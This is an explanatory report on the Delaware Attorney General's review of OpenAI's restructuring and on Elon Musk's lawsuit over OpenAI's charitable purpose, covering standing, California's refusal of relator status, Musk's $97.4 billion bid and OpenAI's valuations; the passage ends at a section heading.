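# The Delaware Attorney General's review of OpenAI and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company

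## OpenAI's nonprofit, Delaware's review and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. In 2024 it made plans to restructure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plans from October 2024 to October 2025 and let a revised version go ahead. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to stop the restructuring, but he lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Both the review and the lawsuit concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose. A nonprofit's charitable purpose is the public aim stated in its founding documents, and it must use everything it owns for that aim.

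### The nonprofit and its capped-profit arm

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. It was incorporated on December 8, 2015, according to OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI, 2025). Its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a Delaware corporation, gave its "specific purpose" as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source" it (publish it for anyone to use) where applicable. OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020, according to its motion for summary judgment, a request that the judge decide a case without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). The purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence [AGI] benefits all of humanity", and a looser promise to distribute the technology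 replaced the open-source clause. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell, so it at first relied on donations, which totaled about $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020, according to its tax filings. By 2018, its board expected computing costs that donations could never cover. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees held claims on its profits up to a fixed cap, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which adopted the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI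 told investors that the mission came before profit and that the subsidiary might never make a profit.

In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in Musk's case. OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all of its employees, into the for-profit arm. The nonprofit would receive the residual only after profits passed a cap "north of $250 billion." Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 with a right to as much as $20 billion in profits, $2 billion in 2021 with a right to as much as $12 billion, and $10 billion in 2023 with a right to as much as $60 billion. The $60 billion cap was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would double it in about four years.

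OpenAI responds that the nonprofit received fair market value in 2019, based on an independent valuation, through a stake in the subsidiary. Whether or not the price was fair, the nonprofit's wealth from then on was mainly its stakes in the for-profit arm, and its influence was its control over that arm.

### The plan of late 2024

By 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI told California that many had declined to invest because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change. The company had promised to convert within two years or give investors their money back, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*. Altman had already shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, and one aim was to remove the nonprofit from "formal control".

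At the end of December 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it planned to set up a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors, under Delaware law, must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company materially affects. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) noted that OpenAI's announcement left open who would control the new company, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) described the first proposal as one that would remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business. According to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI defended that change as necessary for raising money, because a $40 billion funding round depended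 on finishing the transition by the end of 2025. It also said the nonprofit would keep a stake that grew with the company. In May 2025, after talks with both states, OpenAI dropped this part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The word "conversion" caused much confusion. Jennings opened her review on news that the nonprofit itself would become a for-profit company. OpenAI has always rejected that description because the nonprofit would continue to exist and only its for-profit arm would change its legal form. That is correct, but under the first plan the surviving nonprofit would have held shares in a business it no longer directed.

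### A nonprofit corporation and a charitable trust

A nonprofit corporation owns its property outright, and its directors decide how to use it, but they may use it only for the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Under OpenAI's founding documents, its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", in the words of a California deputy attorney general. A nonprofit may still own a business. OpenAI points to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. But a nonprofit with such a purpose may not divert its assets, or their value, to private ends.

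Under the California case law that Gonzalez Rogers applied, a charitable trust requires a giver who shows an intention to create a trust, some property, and a charitable purpose. Whoever holds the property must then follow the giver's terms. A gift to a nonprofit corporation does not always create such a trust. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of trust law that American courts often draw on, the answer depends on the gift's purpose. A gift to a university creates a trust if the money is for medical research, but not if it is for the university's general purposes.

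The certificate therefore binds all of OpenAI's assets, whoever gave them, while a trust would bind only the donated property, on the donor's terms. Musk's central claim was that his donations had created such a trust. He said he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it stay open source. OpenAI replied that the money was a general gift without conditions. A court could reject Musk's trust claim without affecting the duties under the certificate, which is one reason the lawsuit and the Delaware review could run in parallel without deciding the same question.

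Delaware's attorney general enforces the certificate because state law makes the office the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case, as the Delaware Department of Justice put it, are "all of humanity". An ordinary company's shareholders can sue directors who stray, but a charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves are usually too many and too scattered to act for themselves. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* called the attorneys general of Delaware and California OpenAI's "primary regulators" and warned that the first restructuring plan would end their ability to protect the charitable purpose on the public's behalf.

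### Jennings's letter and California's review

Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, with a letter to OpenAI's lawyers. She asked for more information about the reported plan and for a chance to review the terms of any transaction before OpenAI completed it. Her reason was that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in seeing that "charitable assets are not transferred to private interests without due consideration". A deal of this size is much harder to unwind once investors have paid and assets have moved. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, responded that under any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive "full value for its current stake".

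Delaware does not often intervene in this way. A spokesperson for Jennings said the cases that do arise usually involve nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. For the OpenAI case, Jennings hired a New York law firm, Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser.

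California ran its own review because OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees charities that hold assets in California. On December 6, 2024, Bonta's office asked OpenAI to explain, by January 8, the restructuring, how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth. The California and Delaware offices coordinated their work. Fortune described the plan as needing approval from both, whereas Axios wrote only that Jennings could in theory challenge it. Jennings closed her review with a Statement of No Objection, which fits Axios's more cautious wording.

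### Musk's donations and his two lawsuits

Musk was co-chair of OpenAI's board with Altman. By OpenAI's account, he insisted that the founders announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others did not give. He gave far less. The summary judgment order and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) both put his contributions at about $38 million. The order's total includes $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the rent, the total is about $25 million, or five quarterly payments. Musk gave the money through intermediaries, at first YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had tax-exempt status. Later he used donor-advised funds, which are accounts at other charities. The donor gives up ownership of the money for an immediate tax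 deduction and keeps only the right to advise on where it goes.

The higher figure comes from the same judge, Gonzalez Rogers. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), written ten months earlier on a thinner record, she referred to Musk's "undisputed $44+ million donations" without a breakdown. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer claimed a similar amount, about $45 million, for the years up to 2018. The Republic reports $40 million plus four Tesla cars. The cars would not account for the $6 million gap between $38 million and $44 million, which remains unexplained, so the $38 million figure is safer because it is itemised.

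The founders fell out in 2017. They all saw that donations would not pay for AGI, and they discussed a for-profit arm. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the chief executive job, and later proposed to fold OpenAI into Tesla. Musk based his case on other passages in the same correspondence. In September 2017 he told his co-founders to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020. In March 2023 he started xAI, a competitor.

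Musk first sued OpenAI on February 29, 2024, in a California state court, and withdrew that case on June 11, the day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it. On August 5 he filed a new suit in federal court. An amended complaint on November 14 added xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, as plaintiffs and named Microsoft among the defendants. It contained 26 claims, including antitrust violations and fraud. The claim of breach of charitable trust bore most directly on the restructuring.

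Seven weeks into Jennings's review, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that halts conduct until a case is decided. In a later filing on remedies, OpenAI (2026) dates the request to November 29, 2024. The injunction would have barred any step towards turning the nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise and any transfer of its material assets. The request also covered alleged pressure on investors not to fund competitors, overlapping board seats with Microsoft, and business with firms in which the defendants had a financial interest.

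The review and the lawsuit soon overlapped. On December 29, according to Business Standard, Jennings told the federal court about her review in an amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to the case. OpenAI told the judge about Musk's February 2025 offer to buy its assets for $97.4 billion. That April it also told the judge, in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), that California had refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. Musk's main claims survived OpenAI's motion for summary judgment, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Three weeks before jury selection, OpenAI went back to the attorneys general and urged them to investigate Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

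### Timeline to December 2026

| Date | Restructuring and state reviews | Musk's lawsuits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 29, 2024 | | Musk sues in California state court | OpenAI |
| June 11, 2024 | | Musk withdraws the state suit | OpenAI |
| August 5, 2024 | | Musk sues in federal court | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| October 9, 2024 | Jennings opens her review | | Delaware Department of Justice |
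| November 14, 2024 | | Musk files an amended complaint | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| November 29, 2024 | | Musk moves for a preliminary injunction | OpenAI |
| December 6, 2024 | California sends OpenAI its questions | | The Markup |
| December 29, 2024 | | Jennings submits an amicus brief | Business Standard |
| February 10, 2025 | Musk and other buyers bid for OpenAI's assets | | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
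| March 4, 2025 | | Judge denies the preliminary injunction | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| April 9, 2025 | | OpenAI files counterclaims against Musk | OpenAI |
| April 15, 2025 | | OpenAI notifies the court of California's refusal to let Musk sue for the state | OpenAI |
| May 5, 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control | | OpenAI |
| May 22, 2025 | | Musk files a second amended complaint | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
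| October 17, 2025 | | OpenAI moves for summary judgment | OpenAI |
| October 28, 2025 | Jennings issues a Statement of No Objection | | Delaware Department of Justice |
| January 15, 2026 | | Judge denies OpenAI summary judgment | MLex |
| April 6, 2026 | OpenAI asks both attorneys general to investigate Musk | | Bloomberg Law |
| May 18, 2026 | | Advisory jury finds the claims late; judge dismisses them | AP |

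## Who may enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose

Before Musk could argue that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, he had to show that he had standing, the legal right to bring that claim. The rules on standing are strict for charities because otherwise almost anyone could sue one. American law has traditionally left enforcing a charity's purpose to the attorney general, with exceptions for people who run the charity or have a special stake in it. Jennings and Musk each claimed a role in enforcing OpenAI's purpose, while OpenAI wanted only the states to have one.

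### Delaware's brief and Musk's reply

A month after Musk asked for his injunction, Jennings told the federal court in an amicus brief of December 29, 2024, that she was reviewing OpenAI's proposed changes, according to Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025). Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) also described the brief as notice of an investigation, and neither outlet reported that she had sided with Musk or OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) wrote that Jennings and Bonta had filed papers "challenging the proposed business structure", though to protect the public interest and not to stop the plan, as Musk wanted. "Challenging" seems too strong for Jennings's notice, and it fits Bonta worse. Musk had named Bonta as a defendant only because he had not responded to a request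 to join as a plaintiff, and Bonta asked the court to remove him from the case.

The argument for leaving enforcement to Jennings is that she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. She could ask for the terms of a deal before it closed, hire her own advisers and negotiate changes. She could do so for the public at large, whereas a donor speaks only for himself. When she let the recapitalization proceed in October 2025, she said that she and Bonta had an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable to its responsibilities", especially on safety (Delaware News, 2025).

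Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, expected the brief to hurt Musk. In a blog post that Reuters quoted, he wrote that Delaware's monitoring "should definitely undercut a judge's willingness to enjoin" the transaction. That view is reasonable, since an injunction before trial is an emergency measure, and the need for one is less urgent if a public official with power to object is already examining the deal. But Gonzalez Rogers did not mention the brief when she ruled on the injunction in March 2025, so it is unclear whether it influenced her.

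The judge admitted the brief and allowed Musk to respond. According to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025), Musk argued in January 2025 that the investigation was welcome but late, and that Delaware had already "dropped the regulatory ball" and could not protect the plaintiffs' interests in any case.

The charge of lateness had some basis. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, but Jennings did not write to the company until October 2024. OpenAI has said that it announced the 2019 structure publicly and reported it to California's attorney general, citing a filing from November 2020. California therefore had notice about four years before Bonta's office sent its questions. OpenAI can use the same facts in its defense, because regulators who know about a structure and leave it alone for years may have found nothing wrong with it. The argument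 was also awkward for Musk, because he too had known about the for-profit plans and the advisory jury later found his own claims late.

The other half of his response is harder to answer, because a restructuring could satisfy the certificate of incorporation and still break a promise to a donor. Jennings could approve it without deciding whether OpenAI had made Musk such a promise. Her review also could not remedy xAI's complaint, which was about competition for investors.

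Yet Musk relied on the attorneys general when it helped his case. That same week his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked both of them to arrange an auction of OpenAI's charitable assets. In his injunction papers, Musk also argued that OpenAI had "not received, and may never obtain, proper approvals" from California and Delaware, and that "absent such approval" the court should step in. This implied that approval would matter. After the two states let the recapitalization go ahead, Toberoff changed position. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) quotes his statement that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". "Hastily" is questionable because the review had lasted more than a year, although the version of the deal that kept the nonprofit in control was less than six months old.

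### OpenAI's case for leaving it to the states

OpenAI challenged Musk's standing throughout the lawsuit. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had no standing to bring the trust claim and that there was "otherwise no charitable trust for Musk to enforce". In April 2026, after Musk changed what he was asking for, OpenAI explained what this meant for the attorneys general.

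In January 2026 Musk told the court that he wanted the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion in wrongful gains. On April 7, less than three weeks before the trial, he dropped that demand and said any money should go to the nonprofit. He also asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, and undo the October 2025 recapitalization. He wanted the court to order OpenAI to keep its original commitments and to retain the power to enforce that order against any future product release, fundraising round or corporate transaction.

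OpenAI responded three days later that such an order would "displace the ongoing supervisory role" of the two attorneys general. It argued that they had spent over a year on the structure Musk wanted to overturn and still had jurisdiction over the nonprofit. OpenAI considered it absurd for a federal court in California to manage a Delaware nonprofit indefinitely. It also reminded the judge of Musk's "absent such approval" argument, saying that the states had now given their approval after negotiating changes to the plan, and that Musk had not tried to stop the deal when he learned of its terms in September 2025. "Approval" is a strong word for Jennings's Statement of No Objection, but OpenAI's point about Musk's earlier argument holds either way.

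OpenAI cited section 5223 of the California Corporations Code against Musk's request to remove Altman from the board. It said the section allows only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general to ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director. Musk was none of these. He had cited two cases in support of his request, but California's attorney general was the plaintiff in both.

OpenAI also argued that Musk lost his standing to sue when he gave up the money. A derivative claim is one that a person brings on an organization's behalf, with any recovery going to the organization, and the judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring derivative claims for the nonprofit. Musk could therefore ask for the money himself and appear to be trying to profit from a charity, or ask for it to go to the charity and face OpenAI's objection that he had no right to ask.

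OpenAI's argument is weaker than it looks because it treats Musk like a shareholder suing for a company, when he was also suing as the alleged creator of a trust. Someone who sues to enforce a charitable trust ordinarily asks the court to restore the property to its charitable use, not to give it back to him. If Musk had standing to enforce a trust, it was natural for him to request a remedy that benefited the charity. OpenAI's objection to the timing of the request was stronger, because Musk had told the court for months that he wanted something else and the parties had prepared for trial on that basis.

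The day before Musk changed his demands, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to both attorneys general urging them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to block the restructuring. Kwon wrote that Musk had "repeatedly attempted – and failed – to wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain", Bloomberg Law reported. Kwon presented Musk as the threat to the charity he claimed to be defending, and the attorneys general as the right people to protect it from him. The letter was also useful to OpenAI in its dispute with a competitor.

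### Why California turned Musk down

California's attorney general can grant a private person relator status, which is permission to sue on the state's behalf. Musk and Zilis applied for this status in connection with their federal case, but the attorney general refused and served the decision on April 14, 2025.

The office did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest, according to The Star. It was also concerned that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets, which he had offered to buy two months earlier, for his own use. On the complaint about OpenAI's tax-exempt status, the office wrote that such matters were to "be determined by the Internal Revenue Service". OpenAI later quoted that passage back to the office.

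Musk objected the next day. Eslinger (2025) reported in *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI* that, in Musk's view, the office appeared to "misapprehend" his complaint and its derivative claims, and that it "mischaracterizes or misunderstands" the group of investors behind the bid. He had a point about the derivative claims, since they were meant to recover money for the nonprofit. But granting relator status lets a private person sue in the state's name, so the decision depends on trust as well as law, and Musk owned a competitor of the charity he proposed to sue for.

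Musk claimed, among other things, that OpenAI's leaders had engaged in self-dealing, meaning transactions between the nonprofit and businesses in which its own directors had a financial interest. Under section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, the attorney general may sue over self-dealing. So may the corporation itself, a member acting in its name, a director, an officer or a relator, provided that the attorney general joins the case as a party. Musk and Zilis had once been members of OpenAI, but Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March 2025 that former membership was not enough. They were still waiting for California to decide whether to grant them relator status, which would have allowed them to sue. California refused, and on May 1 the judge dismissed Musk's derivative claims of breach of fiduciary duty for lack of standing.

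However, California's decision did not apply to the trust claim. A relator relies on the state's right to sue, but Musk said he had his own right to bring the trust claim.

### Footnote 11 and the donor's right to sue

The judge dealt with that right in a single footnote, number 11, of her March 2025 order. She began with section 5142(a) of the California Corporations Code, which sets out who may sue over a breach of charitable trust by a nonprofit corporation:

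- the corporation, or a member suing in its name
- an officer
- a director
- a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the trust's assets
- the attorney general, or a relator

Judge Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that since Musk no longer had any position at OpenAI, "any standing must come from an interest in OpenAI's assets". One such interest is a reversionary interest, which is a right to get property back if a condition fails. For example, a donor might give land to a school on the terms that it returns to the donor's family if the school closes.

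A person who gives money away outright usually keeps no interest in it. Musk said he was a settlor, someone who creates a trust by handing over property for a stated purpose, but the statute does not mention settlors. The judge turned to the Restatements of Trusts, which are not binding, and the two most recent versions differ on whether a settlor may enforce a charitable trust.

Under section 391 of the *Restatement (Second)*, published in 1959, a settlor cannot sue to enforce a charitable trust merely because he created it, since he has parted with the property and the attorney general represents the public. Section 94 of the *Restatement (Third)* allows the settlor to sue, along with the attorney general, the trustees and anyone with a special interest in the trust. The argument for the newer rule is that attorneys general have many charities to watch and few staff to do it, while donors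 know what they gave and why. The argument for the older rule is that a rich donor with a grudge can keep a charity in court for years, and OpenAI describes Musk in roughly those terms.

Gonzalez Rogers chose the newer rule. "For purposes of this motion", she found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor given the modern trend in that direction", and she noted that some California authorities had followed the *Restatement (Third)*. She did not explain how a settlor meets the statute's requirement of an interest in the assets, which is probably the weakest part of the footnote. Limiting the finding to that motion left her free to reconsider it. But she also denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss on this issue and told the parties that she needed no further briefing on it.

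Musk had given through YC.org and donor-advised funds, so OpenAI could argue that these intermediaries were the real donors and that Musk was not a settlor. The judge rejected that argument when she denied summary judgment in January 2026. Musk did not lose standing by giving his $38 million through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The ruling matters well beyond Musk's case because many wealthy Americans give in the same way.

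### Why the injunction failed

Musk did not lose on standing on the trust claim in the March 2025 order, though many readers thought he had. Lovely made the same mistake in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, writing that the judge "found Musk's standing uncertain" and would have considered an injunction justified if he had clearly had standing. The mistake is understandable, because standing was a problem for three of the four things that Musk, Zilis and xAI had requested.

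| What the plaintiffs wanted to stop | Standing | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on investors not to fund competitors | Musk had none, so she considered xAI alone | Almost no evidence of a boycott or of irreparable harm |
| Overlapping board seats with Microsoft | None | Both people had left their OpenAI roles before the plaintiffs raised the claim |
| Steps towards turning OpenAI into a for-profit | Sufficient, for Musk as a settlor | Whether a trust existed was a "toss-up" |
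| Business with firms in which defendants had an interest | None | Musk and Zilis were not members, directors, officers or relators |

On the trust claim, she accepted Musk's standing and refused the injunction because he had not shown that he would probably win.

Fortune (2025) gave a subtler version, in which Musk would have no standing if his donations had not created a trust. This is partly right, since Musk could not be a settlor without a trust. If a trial had shown that no trust existed, he would have lost his claim to standing, but he would also have lost on the merits because there would have been no breach. At the injunction stage, the judge let him argue that his donations had created a trust and found the evidence evenly balanced.

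If Jennings or Bonta had brought the claim that the judge assessed, either attorney general would have faced the same doubt about whether Musk's gifts created a trust. Lovely's reading wrongly makes it sound as though the case against OpenAI was complete and lacked only the right plaintiff, which either of them could have been. They could also have enforced the certificate of incorporation without proving anything about Musk's gifts, but that would have been a different case.

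### Does a state's review displace a donor's claim?

OpenAI's argument works better against some of Musk's demands than against his right to sue. Section 5142(a) allows people with an interest in the assets to sue, as well as the attorney general. They must notify the attorney general of their lawsuit, and the attorney general may intervene. These rules would have little point if a private claim ended whenever the state became involved. The *Restatement (Third)* also allows settlors to enforce charitable trusts alongside attorneys general.

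The reviews and the lawsuit also covered different events. Jennings and Bonta examined a restructuring planned in 2024 and completed in 2025. Much of Musk's case was about what OpenAI had done with his donations before then. His nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. OpenAI quoted this to show that Musk had no grounds for trying to undo the recapitalization. It is good evidence for that, but also evidence that the states' decision could not have resolved the rest of his claim, since a Statement of No Objection to a 2025 deal does not settle whether a transfer in 2019 broke a promise made in 2015.

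OpenAI's argument was stronger where the two did overlap. Undoing the recapitalization would have meant overturning, at a competitor's request, terms that two states had negotiated on the public's behalf. Supervising every future product release would have made the court a second regulator, possibly with different views on what the charitable purpose required. A judge could recognize Musk's right to sue and still refuse such remedies out of respect for the attorneys general, which seems the most sensible way to reconcile the two roles.

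Gonzalez Rogers sent the trust claim to trial eleven weeks after both states had let the recapitalization close, which suggests that their reviews had not displaced it. The parties disputed whether jurors should see the attorneys general's decisions, as Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* recorded in February 2026, and Musk asked the judge to exclude documents about the reviews. The May 2026 dismissal was based on the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim, so it did not settle how far a donor can pursue such a claim after a state has completed its review.

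The dismissal also did not settle which state's law should govern. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about how a corporation governs itself, and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations argued to Bonta that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI declined to debate the question, saying it was not "profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both offices. Gonzalez Rogers applied California law to the trust claim in March 2025 without discussing the alternative, and she used California case law again in January 2026. OpenAI relied on California's section 5223 when it opposed Altman's removal, even though removing a director is clearly an internal affair of a corporation.

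## Musk's takeover bid and the value of the nonprofit's interest

An attorney general who reviews a charity's restructuring has to judge whether the charity is getting fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither is forced to deal. This was hard in OpenAI's case because the nonprofit's main assets, a claim on profits above the investors' caps and control of the for-profit arm, had no market price. Musk first proposed an auction of these assets and then made an offer himself.

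### The request for an auction

On January 7, 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff wrote to Jennings and Bonta about the December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have held shares in a business it no longer controlled. He said they had to ensure that the charity received at least fair market value for its assets. According to Associated Press' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (2025), he wrote, "We assume you will provide a process for competitive bidding", and asked about its terms and timing.

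Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "Elon is engaging in lawfare." OpenAI had already said that independent financial advisers would value the charitable assets.

Both methods have weaknesses. An adviser has to estimate profits many years ahead, and OpenAI's board would be paying for an estimate that the company's executives and investors wanted to be low. An auction produces an actual price, but it only makes sense if the charity is willing to sell, and the most likely bidders for OpenAI were its competitors. OpenAI later told the court that Musk's demand had no legal basis and that the auction would have benefited "Musk and his associates".

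### The offer and its refusal

On February 10, Toberoff (2025) sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent to buy "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. The price was $97.375 billion, which most news reports rounded to $97.4 billion. The buyers were xAI, Baron Capital Group, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management, Eight Partners VC and others not named in the letter.

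Nobody can buy a nonprofit corporation the way they can buy a company, although headlines often described Musk's offer as a bid for OpenAI. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, explained in *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025) that a nonprofit's assets can be sold, as those of many nonprofit hospitals have been. The nonprofit's board would decide whether to sell, and the attorneys general and courts would be involved in a sale this large. Musk's group would have acquired what the nonprofit owned, and the nonprofit would have continued to exist with a large amount of cash. It would have had to spend that money on its mission.

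*Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the buyers expected to pay entirely in cash and did not make the deal conditional on borrowing. But they wanted to inspect the business before committing, a process called due diligence, and asked for access to OpenAI's facilities, books, records and some of its staff. They also planned to review financial projections in detail, including those of the for-profit entities, focusing on what drove revenue growth and operating earnings. Such requests are ordinary in a takeover, but OpenAI had good reason to be wary of them because one of the buyers was xAI. The final price would also depend on negotiation, so the offer was less firm than its exact figure suggested.

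The offer was to expire on May 10 unless, before then, the two sides agreed to a sale, both abandoned the deal, or OpenAI declined in writing. Altman publicly rejected it the day it arrived. The board voted unanimously against it on February 14, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that "OpenAI is not for sale", Law360 reported.

In a court filing on February 12, quoted in Zawya's *Musk will pull OpenAI bid if ChatGPT maker remains a non-profit*, Musk's lawyers wrote that he would withdraw the bid if the board agreed to preserve the charity's mission and take the "for sale" sign off its assets "by halting its conversion". Otherwise, they argued, the charity should receive "what an arms-length buyer will pay for its assets", meaning a buyer with no ties to the seller. The board rejected the bid two days later, which made the offer to withdraw it moot. OpenAI met part of Musk's condition on May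 5, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. But it still planned to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC, and Musk continued his lawsuit.

### Why a refused offer could still matter

Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Goldman that merely making the bid "sets a floor". OpenAI's board could still accept less for the nonprofit's interest, but it would "have to explain why it's not worth that or that they're offering something better".

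Her reasoning applies most clearly to the first restructuring plan. Suppose the nonprofit had given up control and its claim on future profits in return for shares worth $40 billion. OpenAI's own investors and executives would have been on the other side of that deal. An attorney general could have asked why the board took $40 billion from insiders after refusing $97 billion in cash from an outsider. Without the bid, regulators would have had only the advisers' estimates to compare with the insiders' terms.

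The board reasonably answered that a charity does not have to sell to the highest bidder. Delaware has a stricter rule for ordinary companies. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes*, directors who have decided to sell a company must seek the best price for its shareholders. The shareholders are about to be paid off, so getting a good price is the main thing the board can still do for them. Chan Loui suggested a similar duty for OpenAI when she said that a company considering a sale must at least consider unsolicited offers.

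The Revlon rule may not apply to a charity, because a charity has no shareholders to pay. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the same court held that those who control a charitable foundation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. A high price protects the assets, but a sale could still damage the goals if the buyer used the assets in ways the charity was founded to prevent. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so its directors could reasonably care who would control its technology. OpenAI complained that the buyers' letter did not "so much as acknowledge" that mission.

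In February 2025, however, this answer had an obvious weakness, because the board was refusing to sell control to Musk for the sake of the mission while considering a plan that would take control away from the nonprofit anyway. OpenAI could reply that the new PBC would have the same mission, but its directors would also have to weigh shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit could no longer overrule them. The answer became much more convincing in May, when OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control.

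A charity's board may turn down a high bid because it thinks the sale would harm the charity's purpose. That freedom does not justify selling at a low price to people with influence over the board, which serves no charitable purpose.

### How the bid compares with OpenAI's valuation

Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. At the time of the bid, it was reportedly completing a $40 billion funding round that would value it at about $300 billion. By its recapitalization in October 2025, it was valued at about $500 billion, and in April 2026 it was aiming to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of $852 billion, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

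| Date | Valuation of OpenAI | Musk's bid as a share of the valuation | Value of a 25 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | 62 percent | $39 billion |
| February 2025 | $300 billion | 32 percent | $75 billion |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 19 percent | $125 billion |
| April 2026 | $852 billion | 11 percent | $213 billion |

The 25 percent stake is only an illustration, but it shows how much the comparison with Musk's bid depends on the valuation date. Such a stake would have been worth as much as the bid once OpenAI's valuation reached about $390 billion, which is well above its valuation at the time of the bid and well below its valuation eight months later. Someone who thought OpenAI was worth $157 billion in February 2025 would have found the bid very generous, since it offered more than three-fifths of that amount for the nonprofit's interest alone.

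The $300 billion figure is the fairer comparison because it was closest in time to the bid. If that figure included the $40 billion investors were about to put in, the existing business was worth $260 billion, and the bid was 37 percent of that.

In February 2025 the nonprofit did not yet have an ordinary percentage stake, so none of these percentages shows what it owned then. Its claim began only after more than $250 billion in profits. It might therefore receive almost nothing if OpenAI became a successful but ordinary software company, and most of the money if OpenAI built AGI and earned trillions. Two honest appraisers who disagreed about how likely AGI was could have valued the claim tens of billions of dollars apart.

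### Shares and control

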